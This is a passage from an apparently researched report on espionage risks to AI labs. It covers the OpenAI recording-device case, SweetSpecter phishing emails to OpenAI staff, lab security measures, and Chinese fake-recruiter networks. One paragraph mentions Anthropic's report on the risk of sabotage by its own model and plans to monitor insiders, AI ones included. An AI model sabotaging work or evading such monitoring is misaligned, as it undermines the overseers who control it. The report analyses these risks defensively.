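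In a further filing on 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. They said many of these involved "what may be trade secrets". Alfozan appeared to have sorted the files by date, named them according to their content and used AI to transcribe some. Some of the files had apparently gone to Dropbox, an online storage service. His phone contained a photograph of a confidential document about a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company.

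Antena 3 reports a total of more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government it doesn't name. It attributes the recordings to the device behind the television. If the complaint is right, that device can't have made all of them, because it was installed on 28 September and OpenAI found it on 30 September, which allows about 48 hours of recording at most. Recordings from earlier in September must have come from another device or from an earlier visit to the room. They also fall outside the dates in the indictment.

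If the account of the files is accurate, an accident or a single impulsive act is hard to believe. The defence has described Alfozan as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, which fits one home-made gadget better than a collection of recordings of other people's meetings. But the files don't show who was supposed to hear them. Uploading a recording to online storage is different from sharing it, and the published accounts of the filing don't mention a recipient.

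On 24 November Tse ordered Alfozan's release. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to the New York Times. He found that the case before him, which concerned the interception of conversations, did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail. Alfozan had to pay $500,000 towards a $1 million bond. Three old friends, who unlike the consulate would feel the loss if he fled, guaranteed the rest. He also had to wear a GPS monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California.

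Before Tse's remark, a reader might have assumed that prosecutors had filed the simplest charge first and were holding back evidence of spying. That remains possible, but by late November they had told a court that they knew of no such evidence, at a time when they wanted to keep Alfozan in custody and had good reason to mention it. By saying "right now", Tse limited the statement to the case as it stood, and investigators still had hundreds of recordings to examine.

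At the same hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had found 540 recordings on one device and "certainly" had evidence of trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The claim about trade secrets went further than the previous week's statement and made a theft charge easier to imagine, although an employee can have trade secrets on a computer without having committed theft. Prosecutors could bring that charge without alleging that a foreign state was involved.

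The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release order, repeating the October argument about flight. They argued that Alfozan's connections to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with government officials, "create an incentive for him to abandon" the United States, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His lawyer answered that he was obeying every condition of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December and a trial for 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for more time.

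### What officials and OpenAI said

The statements of 13 October, when the complaint became public, had a very different tone from what prosecutors and the judge said in November.

| Speaker | When | What the speaker said about a foreign state or spying |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | 13 October | The intelligence community protects American intellectual property "from foreign threats" |
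| Kash Patel, FBI director | 13 October | Protecting American AI is one of the FBI's "highest counterintelligence priorities" |
| Todd Blanche, attorney general | 13 October | The case was an "alleged attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications" |
| OpenAI | 13 October | Its security programme covers threats from insiders to nation states |
| Prosecutors | Week before 24 November | They were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage or work as a foreign agent |
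| Judge Tse | 24 November | There was "no spy story" before the court "right now" |

None of the October speakers claimed that Saudi Arabia was behind the recorder. Clayton and Patel mentioned the arrest alongside general remarks about foreign threats and counterintelligence, without saying how they were connected. Blanche mentioned Alfozan's nationality, which does not show that his government was involved. Many people who saw these statements probably still concluded that the FBI had caught a Saudi spy.

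The complaint charged Alfozan with interception, not theft, although Craig Missakian, the US attorney whose office is prosecuting him, spoke of "those who seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint". About five weeks later, Missakian's prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had stolen trade secrets.

The officials had something to gain from a dramatic interpretation of the case. Clayton said it showed why President Trump had been right to create a "Super Intelligence Force", and Patel used it to publicise the FBI's work. Their statements may still be true, and they may know things they can't disclose. But they were speaking to the public about an arrest, while the prosecutors in November were answering to a judge. That is a good reason to give the later statement more weight.

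OpenAI had its own interests in the case. It said its models had helped identify the employee, and called the case an example of how AI can address security threats. It also said it had no indications "at this time" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. This is reassuring about the files a lab guards most closely, but OpenAI's list did not include conversations, which a recorder in a conference room would capture. If the November filing is right, those conversations may have contained trade secrets.

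The company also called the device "sophisticated" and said it had advanced encryption and features to avoid detection. According to the complaint, it was based on a product listed on Amazon for $24. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they don't help much in determining who was behind the device, because an engineer at an AI lab would be unlikely to need a government's help to adapt such a product.

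### A job offer, or something more

The royal's messages are the nearest thing in the case to an intelligence approach, and they have at least two plausible readings.

The messages can also be read as ordinary job recruitment. Saudi Arabia wants to build an AI industry and has few citizens with experience at a leading lab. A prominent Saudi who knows one of them would naturally urge him to come home, and might well say that his country needs him. American executives talk to engineers in a similar way. Alfozan's reply about his stock also sounds like one from an employee who is considering a new job and doesn't want to lose money by leaving early.

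The same messages would also fit an intelligence officer at the third of Burkett's six steps, developing the relationship. The appeal to patriotism would test Alfozan's loyalties, and asking when he would leave would draw a useful answer about money.

The royal kept pressing Alfozan to leave OpenAI, which favours the first reading. An intelligence service with a source inside a lab would usually want him to stay, because his access ends when he resigns. But a state could want his expertise more than a flow of documents, and it would get that by hiring him. Both readings can then be true, since a national AI programme could make a genuine job offer in the hope that the new employee would bring OpenAI's methods with him.

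Contact with a Saudi royal is also hard to classify, because the family is large and its members may hold high office, run a business or do neither. In the Twitter case, the courts had evidence of Binasaker's position beside Mohammed bin Salman and of the money he paid. Prosecutors have not publicly described the role of the royal in Alfozan's messages, or alleged that anyone paid for information.

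Prosecutors came closest to connecting the contacts with the recordings in one sentence of their November filing. They wrote that Alfozan was in frequent communication with people affiliated with the Saudi government "at the same time as" he was recording and transcribing meetings. This allegation is only about timing, and he had been in contact with the royal since 2025 at the latest, long before the September recordings, so some overlap was inevitable whether or not the two were related. Evidence of a connection would include a request for something said in the room, a recording sent to an official, or a payment that followed a recording.

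### How newspapers described the Saudi link

Press accounts disagree on whether anyone has shown a link to the Saudi state, partly because "link" can mean several things. National Herald wrote that authorities had not publicly established any involvement by a foreign government. *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Office Allegedly Had Saudi Backing* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that prosecutors alleged Saudi government support. The National Herald article preceded the October filing and Kanchwala's described it, so each is a defensible summary of its source.

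But the phrase "Saudi backing" in the second headline can easily mislead readers into thinking that the kingdom supported the alleged bugging. Prosecutors did not allege that. They had argued that Alfozan enjoyed "considerable support" from the Saudi government as a reason to expect him to flee.

Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) makes a similar mistake in its headline. The article correctly quotes prosecutors, who said that Alfozan had communicated with people affiliated with the Saudi government, but the headline describes Alfozan himself as allegedly affiliated with it. The headline also presents the recording as a fact, although he denies the charge and no court has ruled on it.

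KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, called him an "alleged OpenAI spy" in a headline nine days after Tse's remark. A caption in the same article says that footage from 5 October shows him planting the recorder. According to the complaint, OpenAI had found the recorder five days earlier, and the footage shows him looking behind the television. The caption wrongly presents circumstantial evidence as direct evidence on the point that a jury will have to decide.

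### Applying the four questions

If prosecutors have described the messages accurately, there was contact, and the defence has not publicly denied that the messages exist. The answer to the second question is the clearest so far, because Alfozan was an engineer at OpenAI throughout the period.

Alswaha is a minister, so Alfozan's dealings with him were dealings with the Saudi government. They were partly in the open, at a round table with other guests. The royal may have been acting for the government, for a company or for himself. No public evidence identifies any of these people as working for an intelligence service.

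There is the least evidence about the aim. Prosecutors have attributed only one request to the royal, that Alfozan leave OpenAI and work in Saudi Arabia, and they have not alleged that any Saudi contact asked him for information. If he made the recordings, he may have done so for someone else or for himself. On the Admiralty scale, the claim that Saudi intelligence approached him to obtain OpenAI's secrets would get a 6 for credibility. A single message asking for a recording could change that grade, and the investigation is still open.

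## Phishing emails to AI staff and what the labs say about being targeted

In October 2024 OpenAI announced that a suspected China-based group had tried to send malware to some of its employees. The group had clearly targeted lab staff, and the details OpenAI gave match a security company's account from five months earlier. But the attackers wanted access to the employees' computers, and there is no sign that they tried to recruit anyone. Labs have also tightened security and written policies on disloyal insiders. These precautions are harder to interpret, because a company can have many reasons for taking them.

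### The emails of May 2024

Phishing means sending fraudulent messages to trick people into opening a harmful file or giving away a password. In spear phishing, the sender chooses the recipients individually. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes a spear phishing attempt in which the sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and emailed a small number of employees at their work and personal addresses. The emails had an attachment called "some problems.zip".

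The attachment contained a Windows shortcut file. Anyone who opened it would have seen a document listing ChatGPT error messages, of the kind a customer with a technical problem might send. In the background, the shortcut would have installed SugarGh0st RAT (remote access trojan), malware that lets an outsider control a computer. The attackers could then have taken screenshots, recorded what the employee typed and copied files.

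Proofpoint, which sells email security, had described the campaign in a *Security Brief* in May. It reported fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to "a single leading US-based artificial intelligence organization", which it didn't name. Proofpoint considered the malware unsophisticated but the targeting extremely precise. It had seen only a handful of SugarGh0st campaigns since late 2023, with targets including an American telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body. Almost all the email addresses in these campaigns seemed to be publicly available, so the attackers wouldn't have needed inside help to find them.

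Proofpoint did not say whether the emails got through. OpenAI said they failed, but its evidence is better for work addresses than for personal ones. Its security team contacted the employees it believed the attackers had targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts. OpenAI's summary also called the attempts on personal addresses unsuccessful, but it did not explain how the company knew this, and a company's filters don't normally protect its employees' private email.

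### Are the two accounts about the same campaign?

The Proofpoint and OpenAI reports almost certainly describe the same phishing campaign, which would make OpenAI the organisation that Proofpoint left unnamed. Both describe emails from May 2024 with an attachment of the same name, carrying the same malware, and both call the group SweetSpecter. (Proofpoint adds the prefix "UNK", which marks a group it has not yet observed enough to classify fully.) OpenAI also reproduced one of the emails and credited Proofpoint for the image.

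The evidence for the emails is unusually good because Proofpoint had analysed the malicious file, and OpenAI had checked what happened to the emails and spoken to the employees. Both companies stood to gain from publicity, since Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks and OpenAI wanted to show that its defences worked. But they published enough technical detail for other specialists to check much of their account.

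The reports do not provide two independent judgements about who was responsible. OpenAI learned of the emails from what it called "a credible source", and it relied on a credible source's assessment to attribute related ChatGPT accounts to SweetSpecter. It didn't name the source, which may have been Proofpoint. On the Admiralty scale, the claim that someone sent these emails to OpenAI staff could be rated 1, but OpenAI's agreement about who sent them shouldn't raise the attribution's rating.

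### How strong is the link to China?

Proofpoint linked the OpenAI emails to earlier SugarGh0st campaigns using two pieces of technical evidence. The shortcut file was nearly identical to samples that Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, had published in 2023, though an imitator could have copied those. Proofpoint also found that the internet domain controlling the new malware had briefly shared a server address with a domain from an earlier campaign, which is harder to explain as imitation.

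Most of the evidence that Chinese speakers ran the earlier campaigns came from Cisco Talos. Its researchers found that the last people to edit two decoy documents had user names in Simplified Chinese. They also noted that SugarGh0st derives from Gh0st RAT, which Chinese hackers had long used, and that Chinese hackers had targeted Uzbekistan before its foreign ministry became a target in 2023. Proofpoint found similar language traces but had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution.

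None of this is conclusive. Anyone can type a Chinese user name into a document's settings, and Proofpoint describes Gh0st RAT as a "commodity" trojan. Cisco Talos later cited the May campaign as an example of SugarGh0st's "wider adoption". If that means more groups now use the malware, finding it on a computer is weaker evidence of who put it there.

A group of Chinese speakers in China might work for a company, a government or themselves. Proofpoint wrote that it could not attribute the campaigns "with high confidence to a specific state objective". It thought the attackers were probably after non-public information about generative AI, given whom they targeted and their interest in reaching "technical personnel". OpenAI added that the group's previous reported targets were political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. Ordinary criminals have little use for a foreign ministry's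 files, so that history makes a state more plausible.

Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May about American efforts to limit Chinese access to generative AI, and suggested that hackers aligned with China might respond to such restrictions by targeting people with access to the technology. But Proofpoint first saw the malicious file that same day, so the attackers had probably prepared it before the report appeared. They might still have been reacting to the policy, which had been in preparation for some time.

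Some journalists preserved these uncertainties better than others. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) attributed the emails to "a Chinese-speaking hacking group", which is close to what the evidence supports. The subheading of Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* says that a Chinese "nation-state attack group" had used an earlier version of the malware, a claim that Proofpoint's brief doesn't make. When OpenAI disclosed its case in October, Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, reported renewed concern about "bad actors in Beijing". OpenAI encouraged this interpretation by putting "China-linked cyber activity" in the title of its web page about the case, *SweetSpecter* (2024), although the text calls the group only a "suspected China-based adversary".

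### Why this isn't evidence of recruitment

The emails show that the attackers had chosen particular people at a lab. Mass phishing will reach some AI researchers by chance, but these attackers wrote to fewer than ten people, all linked to OpenAI. They used a pretext that suited its staff and had found some employees' personal addresses as well as work ones.

But a recruiter following Burkett's six steps needs the target's cooperation, whereas the SweetSpecter phishing emails needed only one careless click to work. The malware could then have copied files without the employee's knowledge, and the attackers would have had no reason to learn whether the employee was lonely, in debt or angry with a manager.

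The request for "technical personnel" is a little closer to a human approach, because the sender seems to have hoped to be passed on to someone else. The aim may have been to get the attachment to an employee with more valuable access. A reply could conceivably have led to a longer conversation, but neither Proofpoint nor OpenAI described one.

When OpenAI investigated the attackers' infrastructure, it found that some ChatGPT accounts were using it. The accounts mostly asked about software vulnerabilities and for help with code. One user asked for themes that would interest government employees and attachment names that wouldn't be blocked. Another request was for variations of a job recruitment message the user had supplied. OpenAI didn't say who the message was for or whether anyone sent it. A fake job offer can begin a long effort to cultivate a source, but it is also a common way to get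 someone to open a file. The group's other known activity fits the second use better.

SweetSpecter made contact with employees only in the limited sense of sending them emails. The targets were certainly lab staff, and the aim was probably to obtain secrets. A state may have been behind it, but the public evidence doesn't establish that. A stolen computer full of private messages could help a recruiter choose whom to approach later, but there is no evidence that SweetSpecter got that far or intended to.

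### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's messages

According to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

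Two unnamed people familiar with the incident gave this account. They said executives told staff about it at a meeting in April 2023 but decided not to inform the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI.

The executives haven't publicly explained why they believed this. They may have had good evidence, perhaps including the person's identity. But the belief was also convenient, because it supported their decision not to treat the theft as a national security matter, and the company didn't ask law enforcement to check it. The breach is therefore weak evidence either for or against foreign espionage, though slightly stronger against.

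Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical programmes at OpenAI, sent the board a memo after the breach, arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said the reason was leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated.

Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said on the record that the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. She confirmed that he had raised concerns, but she didn't confirm the account of the breach or say that any foreign adversary was involved.

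The hacker may have learned what researchers tell one another about their work, the kind of knowledge a recruiter would want, by getting into the place where they wrote it down. Nobody in this story approached an employee, and an intelligence service that could gain the same access would have less need for a human source.

### Staff screening and locked rooms

In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI and other technology companies were screening employees and applicants more strictly because of fears about Chinese espionage. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* attributes the report to people who worked directly with the companies. These sources described a change in policy, and the summaries of the report do not mention a particular employee at Google or OpenAI whom a foreign service had contacted.

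Some of the pressure to screen staff came from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which had encouraged its portfolio companies to do so. As Saxena noted in a summary for the news site Asia Financial, American lawmakers had questioned Sequoia the year before about its investments in Chinese technology, so it had a reason to look careful. Strider Technologies sells a screening system that uses data about foreign recruitment methods, including Chinese talent programmes, to flag people for further checks. A flag does not mean that anyone has approached the person. One security analyst told the newspaper that just having ties to certain countries could make someone vulnerable.

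A year later, the Financial Times reported much stricter controls at OpenAI. Unnamed people close to the company described a system called "tenting", in which only employees admitted to a project can see its code or discuss it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that the company had introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas and kept internal systems off the internet unless someone approved a connection. The rules made work harder, and one person said, "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing."

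On the record, OpenAI gave a much vaguer explanation, with a spokesperson saying it was "investing heavily" in security and privacy as it sought to lead the industry. The company said it was not responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* also reports that it denied responding to a specific incident.

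The unnamed sources did mention a particular event, the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A person close to OpenAI's security team said this had "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The two explanations are compatible if OpenAI did not regard distillation as a breach, since a rival can do it through ordinary or fraudulent customer accounts without breaking into the company or meeting its staff.

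If the anonymous account is right, it shows that a company's precautions can be misleading evidence of the threat that prompted them. OpenAI did add protections against distillation, but it also added fingerprint scanners and tenting, which can't stop a customer from collecting ChatGPT's answers. The alleged copying seems to have helped speed up defences against several other kinds of threat. OODA Loop's headline then described the background as "foreign spying threats", although its summary centred on a rival company's alleged copying.

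### Insiders in the labs' safety policies

Labs also discuss insiders in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage dangers from their models. In May 2025 Anthropic revised ASL-3, its security standard for models above a certain level of risk. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers, and the revision extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders generally.

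Anthropic explicitly considered that a state might compromise an employee, and declined to promise that its ASL-3 protections would stop that employee. It was acknowledging a limit of its defences, not reporting that an employee had been compromised. A company that had never seen a case might make the same exclusion, because such an insider is very difficult to stop.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out more ambitious plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, including "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI. It also recommends that labs protect powerful models against top-tier states and malicious employees with the highest levels of access, and that controls apply even to the chief executive. Anthropic describes this as an industry-wide recommendation that it cannot commit to unilaterally.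 The plans and the recommendation both appear under a threshold for AI systems that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. They concern what a future model might be worth to an attacker, so they provide little evidence about whom attackers have contacted so far.

Other safety documents are less specific. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against malicious actors "either internal or external", as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 covers only threats caused largely by the model's own actions, which excludes an employee working for a foreign intelligence service.

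Anthropic has disclosed at least one incident involving people with legitimate access. In April 2026 it received an outside tip and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. They used models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, although the route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. The incident is evidence that insiders can get around controls, but not that a state wanted them to, since people may also misuse a powerful model out of curiosity or for profit.

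### What precautions can and can't tell us

A lab that had caught a foreign recruiter would probably tighten its vetting, but so would a lab that had nervous investors, had seen a rival copy its product, or wanted government contracts. Inferring a recruiter from tighter vetting requires some reason to think these other explanations are less likely. For OpenAI and Google, several of them are on record or supported by the same reporting.

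Companies may also take precautions because a law or government order requires them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, whether or not they have had an incident. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Someone who knew only that Anthropic had cut off its foreign staff might suspect that it had found a spy, when it was following an order.

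The inference still has some merit. Tenting slows down research, and companies competing this hard don't usually accept delays for no reason. They may also know things they can't publish, since Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reported that lawmakers have held classified briefings with leading AI firms. A company's willingness to slow its research is reasonable evidence that its executives take theft seriously, but much weaker evidence that the thief they have in mind has contacted their staff.

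None of the lab statements and policies described here confirms that a foreign intelligence service tried to recruit an employee. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said only that hiring the best people "comes with some risks". OpenAI's statement about the recording device did not identify a foreign recruiter, and the reports of staff training about seduction come from people familiar with the training.

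The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that approaches don't happen. *Risk Reporting* recommends that labs give regulators the details of their insider defences in a confidential annex, because publishing them could help a malicious employee. A lab might also be reluctant to reveal that it had noticed a recruiter, especially if it or the FBI was still watching that person. But OpenAI published the SweetSpecter case, including the name of the attachment and a copy of the email, so it is willing to discuss some attempts against its staff once it has stopped them.

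In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about Chinese espionage. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), from Banks's office, reproduces the letter. In its nine questions, the senators asked how the companies vet staff, how many Chinese nationals they employ, how many people have access to model weights, and whether they would notify the government if a foreign-linked actor obtained sensitive information. They did not ask whether anyone acting for a foreign state had approached an employee, so a company could answer every question fully and truthfully without mentioning an approach that its employee had refused.

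## Fake recruiters and cover companies

No lab has confirmed that a foreign intelligence service tried to recruit one of its staff, but Western security services have described in detail how Chinese intelligence recruits people with government jobs. Its officers approach them through cover companies, which are real or invented firms that offer work on a service's behalf. There is good evidence that they do this and that people with government experience have taken money from suspected cover companies. The public evidence that anyone has used this method on AI researchers is much weaker, and the most specific piece is one entry on a fake headhunting firm's website.

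### The Five Eyes bulletin

The Five Eyes agencies released their bulletin on Chinese military intelligence, *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, on 3 June 2026, according to Wired-GOV's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026). In the version that the Government of Canada published, recruitment has five stages:

1. Recruiters advertise for foreign policy or defence analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. They rank the CVs they receive by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information.
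2. If there is an interview, it takes place online. The recruiter may ask about the applicant's government contacts or, with a soldier, about a unit, base or ship.
3. The applicant writes a trial report on a subject such as China's relations with another country, defence in the Indo-Pacific or international trade.
4. The recruiter says the client needs more privileged information for further reports. At some point the conversation usually moves to an encrypted messaging app.
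5. The recruit earns between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report, with offers of more for more sensitive material. The money may come through PayPal, Western Union or cryptocurrency, often from the account of someone the recruit has never met.

An officer following Burkett's six steps has to find a suitable person and work out what that person knows. If the officer posts a job advertisement, suitable people come forward and send a CV listing where they have worked. The trial report serves the same purpose as the telephone directory in Burkett's account. The officer can do all of this from another country. But the method leaves more evidence than a friendship does, because the recruit has messages and a payment that investigators can examine.

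The agencies list security clearance holders as targets, particularly specialists in defence, foreign affairs, and security and intelligence. They also list military personnel, including those stationed in the Indo-Pacific, and people with indirect or peripheral access to government information. The last group includes academics, journalists, freelance writers, think tank employees and anyone with links to the "defence, security, policy and economic sectors".

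AI and technology staff are not on the list. An engineer at a lab that works for the military might have peripheral access to government information, and the agencies also warn "anyone with access to classified or privileged information". But both descriptions would cover many people, and all the examples of trial reports concern foreign policy, defence or trade.

The Canadian version adds broader guidance, which covers people in sensitive positions in the public, private and academic sectors, as well as their friends and families, and mentions "technology considered to be of high strategic interest". This guidance concerns foreign intelligence services in general, so it isn't evidence that Chinese military intelligence is targeting engineers. Even here, the suspicious advertisements ask for analysts of "risk", "geopolitics", "defence" or "foreign affairs". The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*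 from New Zealand's security service, NZSIS, identifies the people particularly at risk as clearance holders, military personnel and those with access to sensitive government information.

The agencies say their work has led to prosecutions, job losses and the loss of security clearances, but the bulletin contains no names. An older case is stronger evidence of the method than any warning because it ended in a guilty plea. In 2018 Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean also known as Dickson Yeo, created a fake consulting company and advertised jobs on LinkedIn and other sites. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025), he collected more than 400 CVs, over 90 percent of them from military and government people with security clearances, and passed them to Chinese intelligence operatives. Yeo pleaded guilty to acting as an agent (NDTV, *Chinese Spies Using Fake Jobs On LinkedIn To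 Get US Government Information*) and went to prison.

According to a 2025 Naval Criminal Investigative Service document, which CNN reviewed and the Texas broadcaster KVIA described, at least one foreign intelligence officer ordered such an advertisement. The officer had told an asset, meaning someone working for the officer's agency, to create a company profile on LinkedIn, post a job there and pursue federal employees who had marked themselves "open to work".

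### The 13 websites seized in June 2026

A week after the bulletin, the FBI seized 13 websites. The US Justice Department, summarising an FBI affidavit, said that unnamed conspirators had been creating the sites since November 2023. Most presented themselves as consultancies, with names such as Centrik Global Consulting and GeoIndopacific, but two used the names of peace foundations.

The conspirators advertised on social media and on job sites including Upwork, Expertia AI, Hubstaff Talent, Wellfound and Post Job Free. *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China*, an Associated Press story carried by 560 The Answer, quotes a passage of the affidavit that also lists LinkedIn. Start-ups use Wellfound to find staff, so some technology workers could have seen the advertisements. But the jobs had titles like "Senior Analyst" and "International Affairs Consultant", and the sites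 explicitly sought current or former US government and military employees.

According to the affidavit, the recruiters used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and gave candidates contracts and confidentiality agreements to make the firms look legitimate. They pressed candidates for "exclusive" or "insider" information, used Telegram and other encrypted apps, and paid from accounts in the names of people who didn't exist.

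Some people accepted the work. According to the affidavit, as quoted by KVIA, the conspirators paid "the various recruits" in the United States from accounts overseas. The Justice Department's announcement does not state how many recruits there were, where they had worked or whether they supplied anything secret. Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026) says in its subheading that the firms persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information. The announcement supports a narrower claim, that the conspirators offered money for sensitive information and paid for reports.

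The public case that Chinese intelligence was responsible rests mostly on the FBI's assertion. Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the bureau's counterintelligence division, attributed the sites to "the Chinese government's intelligence services". The headline of the same announcement has the more cautious phrase "suspected Chinese agents". The supporting details are that the advertisements covered subjects of interest to Beijing, that the recruiters wanted people with access to government secrets and that the money came from abroad. These details fit a Chinese service well, but none identifies one. The recruiters denied that any foreign government was involved.

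The FBI probably has better evidence than it has published. It didn't need to show that evidence to seize the sites, because the affidavit alleged a conspiracy to bribe current and former public officials, identity theft and international money laundering, and none of these offences requires proof that a foreign intelligence service was involved. A judge also approves a seizure warrant after hearing only the government's side, and the announcement names no defendant who could challenge the account in court.

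The bulletin and the affidavit describe almost the same sequence of vague advertisements, paid reports and then pressure for inside information. The FBI helped issue the bulletin and wrote the affidavit, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation under the NATO standard.

The bribery charge also limits what can be learned about labs from this case. Paying a private engineer for a training method would normally be a different crime, such as trade-secret theft. So if the same recruiters had also been writing to AI researchers, prosecutors would have had little reason to mention it in this affidavit.

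### CNN's investigation

On 23 November 2026 CNN reported that the recruiting operation was much larger than the 13 sites. Its reporters analysed the code of suspicious websites and interviewed 12 people whom the supposed firms had approached. (A Bulgarian newspaper's account, 24 Chasa's *Китайски шпиони използват фалшиви обяви за работа*, turns the dozen into dozens.)

LB.ua's *CNN* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, reports that MRDA, supposedly a Malaysian think tank, approached Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon employee, with an offer. He wrote a report using only public sources and earned $1,200. Former colleagues later told him that the organisation didn't exist and that its representative had contacted other Pentagon staff.

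A woman contacted a consultant through LinkedIn and offered him up to $1,000 for reports on Russia and geopolitics. He recorded a video call with her and gave the recording to the FBI. She had claimed a connection with Boston University, which told CNN that it had no record of her and considered the claim fraudulent.

These accounts are valuable because they come from named people who dealt directly with the recruiters. They show that the recruiters contacted and deceived them, and the interest in Pentagon staff suggests that somebody wanted more than a news summary. The accounts can't establish who that was, because Bryant knew only the name of a think tank that didn't exist and the consultant had only seen a face on a screen.

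The link to China depends more on the websites. CNN found several that imitated the style and content of the seized ones. Max Lesser, an analyst at FDD, had found two more that shared web infrastructure with the seized sites or had other links to them. He had also found over 100 other domains, many with similar features. Imitation is weak evidence, since anyone can copy a website. Shared infrastructure is stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on whether unrelated customers could have rented space on the same server.

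Lesser called the seized domains "just the tip of the iceberg" and urged the government to act faster. He has a policy to promote, since FDD wants Washington to deter such operations by Beijing, but he has also published technical details that others can check. Most of the domains stayed online for months after he exposed them in November 2025. An FBI spokesperson told CNN that the bureau was still investigating and that some of its measures might not be visible to the public.

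FDD had linked one of the sites it found in November 2025 to a supposed firm called Nimbus Hub. In February 2026, according to FDD (2026), OpenAI connected Nimbus Hub to people whose operations had ties to Chinese intelligence activity. They had used ChatGPT to write a "social-engineering playbook" for producing flattering, personalised messages quickly. OpenAI could see how the group used ChatGPT, which gave it a different source of information from FDD's server records. FDD does not describe OpenAI's staff as targets.

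Summaries of CNN's report list current and former officials, journalists and trade consultants among the people approached. Outlook India's *The Spies In Your LinkedIn Inbox?* adds "researchers". These were more likely policy researchers than AI laboratory staff, because the assignments the article describes were on foreign policy, military cooperation and regional security.

### Smiao Intelligence and the "AI researchers"

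The clearest claim that fake recruiters have targeted people in AI dates from March 2025. Business Standard's *Shadowy China network trying to lure fired US govt workers, shows research* reported that Lesser told Reuters some consultancies advertising for staff belonged to a larger network aimed at "former government employees and AI researchers". FDD published his evidence in May, describing four companies that appeared to be fake.

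| Company | What it claimed to be | Whom it seemed to want | A sign that it wasn't genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverMerge Strategies | A geopolitical risk consultancy in Colorado and Singapore | A geopolitical adviser, a recruiter with contacts in Washington, an investigative journalist and a human rights analyst | The logos of its "clients" were designers' sample work |
| Dustrategy | A headhunting firm | A networking specialist, a geopolitical risk analyst and an AI researcher, judging by its "case studies" | About 90 percent of its homepage code matched that of Kforce, a real staffing company |
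| Tsubasa Insight | A policy consultancy in Japan | A policy analyst | Its code still contained the name of the Japanese firm it had copied |
| Wavemax Innov | A non-profit research organisation in Singapore | Recently laid-off US government employees | Its code contained hidden references to roofing, copied from a roofer in New Jersey |

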